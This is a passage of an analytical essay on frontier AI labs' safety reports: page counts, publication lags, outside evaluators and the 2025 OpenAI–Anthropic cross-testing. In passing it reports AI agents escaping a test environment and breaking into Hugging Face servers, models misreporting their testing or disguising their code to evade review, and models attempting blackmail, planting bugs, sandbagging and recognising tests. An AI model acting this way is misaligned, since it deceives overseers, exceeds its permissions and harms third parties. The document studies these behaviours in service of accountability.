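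These posts are good evidence that both men will say alarming things about their own company's work, but it is less clear how much courage this took. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Hubinger had said much the same before. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), posted under the username evhub, he judged most current models to be fairly well aligned but was very worried about future ones. He had written the original version for colleagues at Anthropic, and he thanked Marks and many others there for their comments. The company evidently tolerates such candour, to its credit, so the posts did not defy anyone in charge.

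The September remarks by Marks and Hubinger also fall short of the standard that Marks applied to xAI, which he had criticised for a specific missing document. In September the two discussed a problem that the whole industry shares, and Hubinger added some praise for his employer, Anthropic. Neither complained that Anthropic had published a report late, left out a test or misdescribed a result. To show that they hold Anthropic to the same standard on disclosure, they would have to object publicly when one of its reports falls short.

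Researchers may have an innocent reason for rarely criticising their own lab's disclosures in public. A researcher who finds a fault in an employer's draft report can tell the people writing it, but one who notices that a rival's report is missing may have no better option than to post about it. A lab's employees could therefore be just as strict with their own company in private, but outsiders can't distinguish this from a double standard.

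*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) gives some reason to suspect the double standard. Shaya Zarkesh wrote it about three months after leaving Anthropic, where he led a research infrastructure team. He recalls that he did not see the extent of his motivated reasoning until he left, even though he was already questioning the company's effect on the world. He blames this partly on being surrounded by intelligent, well-meaning people who shared his biases. One person's memory is weak evidence about hundreds of colleagues, but it fits what people ordinarily experience when they work somewhere they admire.

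### The dismissals at OpenAI

Speaking openly became riskier, or at least seemed to, when OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident that summer in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident.

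ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details. The researchers' accounts are different. Korbak said that communicating with METR was his job, and that a manager told him, though not in writing, that he was fired for how he had done it. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she was told it was for opening an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove that access.

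In their letter, Korbak and colleagues warn that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI denies punishing anyone for speaking up. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". In the memo, the leader also strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which included continued work with outside evaluators.

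Without the details, outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. Either way, the effect on other employees may be the same. People who don't know exactly what is allowed tend to avoid anything that might not be, and Korbak and colleagues complain that conduct that was normal one month became grounds for dismissal the next.

None of the three lost a job for criticising a competitor. A post like Barak's about Grok, which relied on what anyone could see, would not reveal OpenAI's secrets. Private contact between labs is more likely to suffer. Balesni had been working on joint commitments by several companies to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring, which required him to talk to outsiders a great deal. If researchers become wary of such conversations, they will know less about what happens at other labs and have fewer chances to raise a complaint privately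 before making it in public.

### Zarkesh on distrust between labs

Zarkesh is more concerned about how criticising rivals affects relations between the companies. His letter, dated 26 November 2026, is addressed to Anthropic's staff, whom he considers sincere and altruistic, but he thinks their altruism is part of the problem. If Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, keeping it ahead seems to be a moral duty, and compromises on safety that stop it falling behind become easier to justify. This argument for racing works only if the competitors are untrustworthy, so Anthropic has an incentive to keep a low opinion of them, especially of OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

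He thinks this matters because the labs need to agree on how to slow the development of more powerful models while safety research catches up. Any method will favour some companies, and even with outside evaluators, each lab will have to trust the others' good faith in ambiguous cases. He gives OpenAI credit for publishing its models' perplexity losses, a closely guarded measure of how well a model predicts text, with no assurance that rivals would do the same. He also admits that OpenAI may favour this measure because it suits the company.

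EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports that Zarkesh criticised Amodei for what he took to be a dismissive reference to a major OpenAI safety disclosure. If the reference was dismissive, responses like it would give companies less reason to make further disclosures. Zarkesh also doubts that Anthropic can influence other labs through its own good conduct, since after alienating people "it is difficult to lead them by example".

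Zarkesh probably understates how much influence is possible without trust, even though he credits Anthropic with setting important precedents for safety and transparency. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, believes that the company is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and that it then plans to pause for alignment research and gamble on one decisive action. CA23 calls this plan "deeply flawed" but grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. xAI, for instance, built its alignment audit on a tool that Anthropic had published. Rivals can copy a test or a model card without any agreement, but a joint slowdown is much harder because a company that keeps its side may lose a great deal if the others cheat. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, shares Zarkesh's worry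 about this, and blames the deep split between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race toward ever more powerful models.

So his argument is strongest against a lab that presents itself as the only safe one, and much weaker against a complaint about a missing report. Marks did not claim in July 2025 that only Anthropic could be trusted, and both he and Barak gave their employers' rivals some credit. xAI could answer both men by publishing a model card, as it later did, but no document would have satisfied a rival who thought xAI should not be building AI at all.

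## How to check a claim that a safety report is missing or thin

Anyone can check a complaint about a missing safety report, but it takes more care than a quick search, as an exchange of posts on 3 July 2026 shows. David Rein praised long safety reports as a norm among AI developers. Andy Jones asked whether they were a norm and listed page counts: 319 for Anthropic's Claude Fable, 77 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and 26 for Google's Gemini 3. As far as he could tell, Gemini 3.5 had no report. He then added Meta's Muse Spark, at 160 pages.

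Rein, who appeared as a METR researcher on episode 47 of the AXRP podcast in January 2026, does not work for an AI developer, though METR does test models for the labs, including Fable. Jones's name has been on Anthropic's research papers since 2021, so only his post counts as peer criticism. Anthropic comes first by a wide margin on the measure Jones used, but Rein had already raised the subject of length.

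Most of Jones's figures check out, but the one for Gemini 3.5 is doubtful. Bike4Mind's archive entry *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* also lists the card at 319 pages. Google's Gemini 3 report has 25 numbered pages and a cover, and the last appendix of Meta's report starts on page 156.

### Which model, and released when

Gemini 3.5 is a family of models, so the claim needs to be narrowed to a particular model before anyone can test it. Google unveiled Gemini 3.5 Flash at its I/O conference and planned to release the more powerful 3.5 Pro a month later, according to Engadget's *Google says Gemini 3.5 Flash rivals 'large flagship models'* (2026). Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, dates the Flash launch to 19 May. In November, Google DeepMind's list of model cards included Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash but still had no entry for 3.5 Pro. It is unclear whether Google ever released 3.5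 Pro under that name, but Flash had been available for 45 days when Jones posted.

The date also matters for GPT-5.6. On 3 July only a small group of partners could use it, because the US government had asked OpenAI to start with a limited preview. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) came out with that preview on 26 June. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) replaced it on 9 July, when everyone got access. The later version's contents list runs to page 79, so anyone checking Jones's figure of 77 against it might wrongly conclude that he had miscounted.

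### Whether a report was due

A complaint also has to be based on a promise, or at least a common practice, that covers the release. Accused companies usually argue that the particular release did not need a safety report, or did not need one yet, and seldom deny that such reports matter.

OpenAI made the second argument about deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes long reports. It launched the tool on 2 February 2025 for subscribers to its most expensive plan and published the system card 23 days later, on 25 February. At launch, it had said it would publish the card when it opened the tool to people on cheaper plans. Google made a similar argument that spring when it called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental". Both arguments are weak because anyone willing to pay could use the products from the first day. OpenAI did better with GPT-5.6, when it published a card for a preview that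 the public couldn't buy.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 and told TechCrunch that it would not publish a separate system card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Whether OpenAI owed a report under the White House promise of July 2023 depends on what the promise means by "current industry frontier". If it means the frontier at the time of release, OpenAI probably owed no report, because it already sold stronger reasoning models. If it means the frontier in July 2023, OpenAI owed one, because it advertised GPT-4.1 as better than GPT-4o, the successor to GPT-4.

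The excuse is only partly convincing on safety grounds. GPT-4.1 probably added little danger if, like Grok Code Fast 1, it was weaker than a model already on sale. But outsiders had to take OpenAI's word that it was weaker in the ways that matter, such as knowledge of weapons. OpenAI could easily have published a page comparing GPT-4.1's results with a stronger model's. A month later, it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and published some of the model's safety scores on a new web page, which suggests that it had results to share.

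Google has relied on a stronger model's results more openly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, from December 2025, says that Gemini 3 Flash is unlikely to reach any of the company's critical levels because it is less capable than Gemini 3 Pro, which had reached none. That is a good argument for a smaller model if the company has published the larger one's results, as Google had.

The argument is harder to make for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google says the model has no "meaningful new capabilities" in the areas its framework covers, compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the scores in the web version of the card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), are mixed. The new model scored higher on tasks in a computer terminal (76.2 percent against 70.3) and on financial analysis (57.9 against 43.0), but lower on a broad academic exam and on abstract puzzles. Better coding does not make a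 model dangerous, but hacking uses many of the same skills.

### Where to look

The developer's own website is the best place to search, because news stories and social media posts repeat one another's mistakes. Google's list of model cards includes Gemini 3.5 Flash, last updated on 19 May 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) was public well before Jones posted. A search index had stored a copy by 22 May and the web version by 9 June.

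At launch, handyai also missed it, writing in *Model Drop* that Google had not published a safety card for the model. The same post complained that Google had disclosed no classifications under the Preparedness Framework, which is OpenAI's policy, not Google's. Google may have added the card some hours after the announcement, which would excuse a writer working on launch day but not someone checking six weeks later.

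Jones likely made this mistake because Google keeps its model cards on one page and its full safety reports on another, where it describes its framework. On the second page, Google DeepMind says that the safety reports contain "the full results from our evaluations" and the model cards contain summaries. The only full report there was still the one on Gemini 3 Pro, which matches Jones's figure of 26 pages. He may have looked only there and found nothing on Gemini 3.5.

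His claim was therefore right only if "report" excludes model cards and means a full report of the kind he had counted for Gemini 3. He was right to include the hedge "as far as I can tell", though checking the list of model cards would have made it unnecessary. It would have been more accurate to say that Google had published seven pages on Gemini 3.5 Flash but no full report.

### How late each report was

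With the two dates fixed, the publication lag is a subtraction. The table covers the models that Jones listed.

| Model | First public availability | Date of the report | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | November 2025 | 0–12 |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 28 April 2026 | Up to 20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 0 |
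| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 26 June 2026 (preview card) | 13 days early |

Muse Spark has the second-longest report and may have the longest lag between launch and report. Fortune (2026) covered the launch on 8 April, and Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April. But on launch day, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta described the report as part of what it was presenting, so an earlier version may have been available and 28 April may be the date of a revision. The dates xAI printed on its cards raised a similar problem.

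If the whole report did arrive on 28 April, people used the model for nearly three weeks without some important information. Meta had found that Muse Spark, before safeguards, probably reached the "high risk" category for chemical and biological weapons. Apollo Research, an outside tester, had found that the model recognized tests as tests more often than any other it had examined. Meta then checked whether this affected the model's behaviour and found that it did in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities. By contrast, the shortest document on Jones's list, the one he missed, appeared on the day of release.

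### What a page count measures

Page counts have some value. They are quick to make and hard to dispute, and a company can't describe its tests for biological weapons, hacking and automated AI research in half a page. But the total depends heavily on what else the company puts in the same file.

Comparing the 319 pages of Anthropic's Fable 5 card with the 26 pages of Google's Gemini 3 Pro report exaggerates the difference in their coverage of severe risks, because Anthropic puts nearly everything in one document. The card has 56 pages on the model's scores in coding, science and office work, 34 on its possible welfare, and a 13-page appendix that includes the results of interviews with the model about its circumstances. Google leaves most such material out of its report, which covers only severe risks, and publishes the capability scores in a separate model card.

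A fairer count includes only pages on a subject that all the companies cover. The table below counts pages on tests of three dangerous abilities: helping to make weapons, hacking and automating AI research. It leaves out chapters on safeguards. The counts are approximate because sections often start halfway down a page. The GPT-5.6 figures come from the July version.

| Report | Total pages | Pages on dangerous abilities |
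|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 319 | About 40 |
| Muse Spark | About 160 | About 30 |
| GPT-5.6 | At least 79 | About 33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26 | About 8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7 | Less than 1 |

Anthropic's card is about four times as long as OpenAI's but has only about a fifth more on these tests. Meta's report is twice as long as OpenAI's and has slightly less. Google's still has far less than the others, so Jones's list correctly showed which company published least, but it greatly overstated the differences among the rest.

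Most of Anthropic's extra length is substantive. The card's longest chapter, at 119 pages, covers whether the model behaves as Anthropic intends, while OpenAI gives that subject about 17 pages plus a few more on outside tests. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, called OpenAI's card "a light read" by his standards and said it lacked many things he was used to finding in Anthropic's. But Mowshowitz reads these documents for a living, and a reader with an hour may learn more from a 26-page report than from a 319-page one. A bad result is also easier to hide in a longer document.

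Judging reports by their length also gives companies an incentive to pad them, since adding charts becomes the easiest way to look responsible.

### Comparing the same items

Looking for the same few items in each report is a better way to test whether one is thin. The table compares the three reports that Jones's argument was mainly based on.

| Item | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
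| Severe risks tested | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking, AI research, misalignment | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking, AI research, sandbagging, undermining safeguards | All four types of weapon of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation, AI research, misalignment |
| Results against thresholds | Able to help make known weapons; judged unable to help enough with new ones | High for weapons and hacking; below Critical for hacking | Below every critical level; above the alert threshold for hacking |
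| Safeguards | Described, with results of attempts to break them | About ten pages, including attempts to break them | Less than two pages, with no success rates |
| Outside testers named | METR, UK AI Security Institute, Andon Labs and others | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and others | None |
| Known failures | Many, some told as detailed incidents | Several, mostly as scores | Several, some with transcripts |

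(Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance in a test.)

Google's report is the shortest of the three but covers the most risks. The other two have no section on radiological and nuclear weapons, and no experiment like Google's on whether the model can change people's minds. Google also had early results from an external trial that measured whether AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with real laboratory work. This is the strongest support in the three documents for the objection that a longer report doesn't necessarily cover more.

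All three companies give a clear verdict on each risk, but they differ in how much doubt they admit. Anthropic says its judgement on new biological weapons was "much less clear" than for earlier models, and that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Google reports that Gemini 3 Pro's overall score on a set of AI research tasks was "substantially below the alert threshold". The score appears in a chart, but Google doesn't give the threshold, so readers can't tell how far below it the score was.

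The largest differences are in safeguards and failures. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a powerful AI chip to search automatically for jailbreaks that would work on any request. Google describes its filters and training in general terms. It says internal and external teams continually attack them, but it doesn't say how often the attacks succeed.

Anthropic describes failures from its own offices. In one, the model said it had tested work end to end when it had not. In another, it tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. Readers learn more from such incidents than from a low error rate, because the incidents show what kind of mistake to expect. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 goes beyond what users asked for more often than its predecessor did, though still rarely, and publishes a table showing that the models got worse at avoiding gory content.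 Google also discloses that Gemini 3 Pro solved two of its eleven hacking challenges by an unintended shortcut, and explains why it counted them anyway.

Outside testers sometimes publish their own accounts, which can reveal what a developer's report doesn't emphasize. OpenAI calls the safeguards on GPT-5.6 its most robust yet. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, refused 66 percent of high-risk biology requests on one test and answered 99 percent of harmless ones. The best models refuse over 90 percent of the high-risk requests. OpenAI may have strengthened its filters after SecureBio's test, but the result is a good reason to read OpenAI's chapter on safeguards closely.

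This kind of comparison shows that Google's report on Gemini 3.5 Flash is thin. Google refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for the model's known limitations and training data, and to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, which is itself brief, for severe risks. The 3.5 Flash card names no outside testers and has nothing of its own on bias, one of the subjects that Google promised the White House to cover. Google ran extra hacking tests because earlier Gemini 3 models had crossed the alert threshold. It reports that the model "remains below" the critical level but gives no scores from those tests.

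### Rohin Shah's case against longer reports

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that the main purpose of a frontier safety report is to record that the company has formally judged a model safe to release. He considers it less important to give outsiders enough detail to check that judgement, and thinks critics expect the wrong thing from these reports. On this view, a short report can be complete, and the brief assessment in the Gemini 3.5 Flash card may be all that was needed.

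Shah prefers to put the details in research papers. A new test can be good enough to guide a decision months before it is stable enough to publish, and if Google published early scores, it would have to explain in the next report why they were no longer comparable. He said this is why the Gemini 3 Pro report has so little on the harder of its two sets of hacking challenges. When he asked policy experts what they use the reports for, they often said they valued the details of the tests, but most had never heard of the papers that contained more of those details.

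He was blunter about demands for visible effort. He argued that if outsiders reward companies for seeming to care, a company can boast of spending 1,000 hours on a model even if it ignored what it learned. He said he would refuse requests that served only to signal commitment, and would rather people judge Google on whether it runs the important tests and reports the results to governments and other suitable bodies.

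The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that it might seem "awfully convenient" for a test to be good enough to clear a model but not good enough to be described. He also pointed out that people read model cards because they are excited about a new model, and don't read the papers. Many critics accept that today's models are safe enough to sell. They study the reports because a company's present openness is their best guide to how it will behave when a model is dangerous.

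Shah is right about page counts. Expanding a report from 80 pages to 300 doesn't in itself make anyone safer, and some of the people who write it would otherwise be doing safety research. He is less persuasive about the specific omissions. Naming a tester or stating a threshold takes one line, and neither would need much revision when the tests improve. Papers also tend to come out after the public has started using the model, and critics object to late reports for the same reason.

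He would prefer that third-party auditors examine the questions and the grading, because a bare score such as 10 out of 12 means little to an outsider. This would be better than any report a company writes about itself. But outsiders can rely on an audit only if they know who carried it out and what the auditor was allowed to see, and Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro includes neither detail.

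## Outside testing and labs testing each other's models

Marks and Barak objected that xAI had published nothing about its safety tests of Grok 4. An outside audit, which Shah would prefer to longer reports, addresses a different complaint. A company can publish a long report on a model that nobody else has examined, or let a government test a model privately and publish nothing about it. A company can write a missing report within weeks, but outside tests done after a launch come too late to influence the decision to release that model.

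Researchers at rival labs have rarely complained about a lack of outside testing. In the quoted parts of their posts, Marks, Barak and Jones did not ask whether outsiders had tested a model. Three cases are not many, but the likely reason is that anyone can see when a document is missing, while outside testers often work confidentially, so a rival's researcher can seldom be sure that no outside testing took place. The relevant promise is also weak, since the Seoul signatories only have to explain how outsiders take part, if they do.

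### Whether governments tested Gemini 2.5 Pro

In April 2025 the journalists Nolan and Kahn asked Google whether it had submitted Gemini 2.5 Pro to the UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart. Google had given the UK institute earlier Gemini models, so they had reason to expect that it had. Google's spokesperson mentioned only tests by the company's own staff. Nolan and Kahn thought Google was potentially breaking its Seoul promise to explain the role of outsiders.

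That is a fair reading, though the promise does not require a company to answer reporters. The silence is harder to interpret because signatories of the Seoul text also agree to give their home government details they can't make public. Google's home government is the United States, so it could have told American officials everything without any outsider knowing.

Google named the UK institute as a tester of Gemini 2.5 only in its response to the British lawmakers' letter of 29 August. The public had waited nearly five months for that answer, and it was incomplete. Google did not agree to publish dates, so it is still unclear whether the institute had the model before people started using it on 25 March.

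### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

Labs can test each other's models as an alternative to criticising each other in public. Two days before the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's models in June and July 2025. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic, in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025), tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Both companies compared the results with those of their own models.

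OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other fairly limited access. All the models were already on sale, and OpenAI used the Claude models through Anthropic's public API. The main privilege was that both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models, which would otherwise have interfered with the tests.

OpenAI tested four kinds of behaviour. It checked whether a model follows a developer's instructions when a user tries to get around them, for example by asking for a poem whose first letters spell a secret password. It tried 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, to see how well the models resist jailbreaks. It asked factual questions without letting the models search the web, to see how often they would make something up. It also tested for scheming in 13 scenarios, most of them developed with Apollo Research, and ran each one 100 times. In one, a model has to tidy up the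 code of a test and has information showing that its research funding depends on a low score. OpenAI checked whether the model would plant a bug.

Anthropic relied more on automation. Agents built on Claude produced thousands of simulated conversations in unusual settings, and another agent ran 50 open-ended investigations of each model, averaging about 100 turns per investigation. Anthropic's staff also wrote fictional scenarios by hand in which a model could blackmail someone, leak documents or deny a person medical care.

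| Behaviour | Tester | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Resisting jailbreaks | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly above the Claude models, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worst |
| Making up facts | OpenAI | The Claude models refused up to 70 percent of questions, while o3 answered more and invented more |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, Opus 4 with reasoning and o4-mini did poorly |
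| Helping with misuse | Anthropic | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models |
| Flattering users | Anthropic | All models did it, and Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 most often came to endorse delusions |
| Blackmail | Anthropic | All models attempted it when they had a clear opportunity and a strong incentive |
| Needless refusals | Anthropic | About 4 percent for o3 in extreme cases, under 1 percent for Sonnet 4 |

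The most serious finding was that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini gave detailed help with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks in simulated misuse tests, often after little more than a direct request. OpenAI replied that this broadly matched its own work on disallowed content and that GPT-5, which it had launched earlier in August, did much better. It made similar remarks about GPT-5 throughout its report, so the exercise also gave it a chance to promote the new model.

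Anthropic and OpenAI each published results that favoured the other. Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 in most respects, and OpenAI found the Claude models slightly better than o3 at sticking to a developer's instructions. These results deserve more trust than those that favour the tester, because a company has no obvious commercial motive to report that a competitor's model did better.

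OpenAI's treatment of the jailbreak scores is another sign of good faith. Its staff read many of the supposed failures and concluded that the automatic grader's mistakes caused most of the Claude models' small deficit. In one case, the grader failed Opus 4 for giving a prejudiced landlord lawful advice on choosing tenants. OpenAI could have published the raw scores without explanation, and few readers would have noticed.

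The results on factual questions show why even honest testers can disagree about which model is safer. In a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also made up more answers. In a second test, Sonnet 4 refused 81 percent of the questions about music. OpenAI thought that so many refusals made the models less useful, but conceded that refusing is better than being wrong. On that test, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers, so they differed mainly in how often they guessed rather than refused.

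Both companies acknowledged limits to the exercise. All the scenarios were artificial. OpenAI had developed nearly all its scheming scenarios to catch its own smaller models, so they may have been less effective at catching Claude. Anthropic used Claude to summarize and score most of the conversations, which may have biased the results in favor of Claude models. Anthropic also departed from OpenAI's recommended practice in its test set-up, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage.

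A larger limit is that the companies studied how models tend to behave and did not try to measure how much a model could help someone build a weapon. They also tested models that people were already using. Such testing can embarrass a company into improving its next model, but it could not have helped anyone decide whether to release these ones.

### Whether the labs have repeated it

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have announced a second exchange, and no third company seems to have joined them. Some of the work has continued in other forms. Anthropic later published Petri, the auditing tool that xAI adapted for Grok 4.20. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme also worked with Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, more companies than the 2025 exchange covered. Their study, described on Anthropic's Alignment Science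 Blog, used more than 300,000 scenarios in which two principles conflict.

Researchers can often test a rival's public model without an agreement. An agreement can provide things they can't buy, such as relaxed safeguards, and would be far more useful if it covered unreleased models, but competitors have good reasons to refuse that. In its 2025 report, OpenAI said government institutes and other independent evaluators were best placed to standardize such tests. A year later, the large labs were making promises about testing by outsiders rather than by each other.

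### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would bring outside evaluators into its offices. Ough (2026) reports in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that the evaluators would have desks, badges and access to the company's training and safety procedures. They could publish their main findings on risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's editorial control, and could say what access Anthropic had refused them. Amodei wanted every frontier company to do the same. Musk and Altman expressed support within hours.

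The idea goes further than the external tests in most system cards, where a tester typically receives a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because companies use models internally long before the public does. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, arose much earlier in development. Much of the danger also depends on a company's procedures, which a tester can't examine by questioning a model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the break-in does support it.

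Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving "employee-like access". The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. It had already signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

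OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners and pointed out that OpenAI had acted voluntarily. But he concluded that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise to match Anthropic and give evaluators the same access as an employee. He hoped that OpenAI would treat the agreements as a first step.

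Musk's support has had less visible effect. METR says it has tried out risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but does not list xAI.

### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

In September, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, objected to inspectors reporting only a verdict, which asks the public to trust one more organization. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because the claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to prove or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can form their own view.

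One of her reasons is that labs learn how rivals handle practical problems mainly from public information, because researchers find it socially and legally difficult to share details with competitors in private. She says people have tried to set up such sharing between labs and found it very hard. Cotra often talks to lab researchers who read rivals' system cards to learn their methods but find too little detail to copy them.

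If she is right, Shah's view of these documents leaves out a drawback of thin reports. A competitor can't learn a method from a report that records only that a company judged its model safe.

Cotra also wants to involve scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone but have less to gain from speed. She thinks publication would expose weak evaluators, because a company gains little by hiring a friendly evaluator that has to show its methods and evidence. She concedes that full openness is impossible. METR's own report on the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

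### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had reviewed Anthropic's work before METR staff had desks at the company. Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts of its report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR thought a survey on the use of Anthropic's models was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the level of risk.

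METR published two more documents on 5 November. One, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the company's August report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The review also compared what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes both versions. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In private, its central estimate was just below two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one important indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible,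 because Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it would have left readers more certain than the company was. No researcher at a rival lab could have discovered this, because doing so required the private version.

The longer document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

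METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal index of model ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

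Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the document, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, and to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended on it. METR also printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

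Anthropic thus seems to have kept the central part of Amodei's promise, to publish key findings. The result is much weaker by Cotra's standard, because METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and other scientists would want to check the reasoning in such a case. The redactions also show a problem with her argument. She wants competitors to learn from one another's evidence about risk, but they may also learn how to improve their models faster from evidence about how fast another company is improving its own. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible on grounds of safety as well as profit, but the public has to take the company's word for how much of the hidden material fits that reason.

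### How independent the evaluators are

By the autumn, people were questioning the evaluators themselves. In September, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and whose donors have funded much work on AI safety. At the start of October, Huo (2026) reported for NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* on doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of their science.

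The harshest critic of METR was the blogger SE Gyges. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

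Joe Bak-Coleman made a broader case against the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organizations that published an open letter on how embedded evaluators should work. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces overlapping staff and funding among its members. The head of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. When people involved in the forum pointed Bak-Coleman to its rules on independence, he responded with a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), complaining that the rules check an evaluator's current employment but miss recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The rules also allow donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

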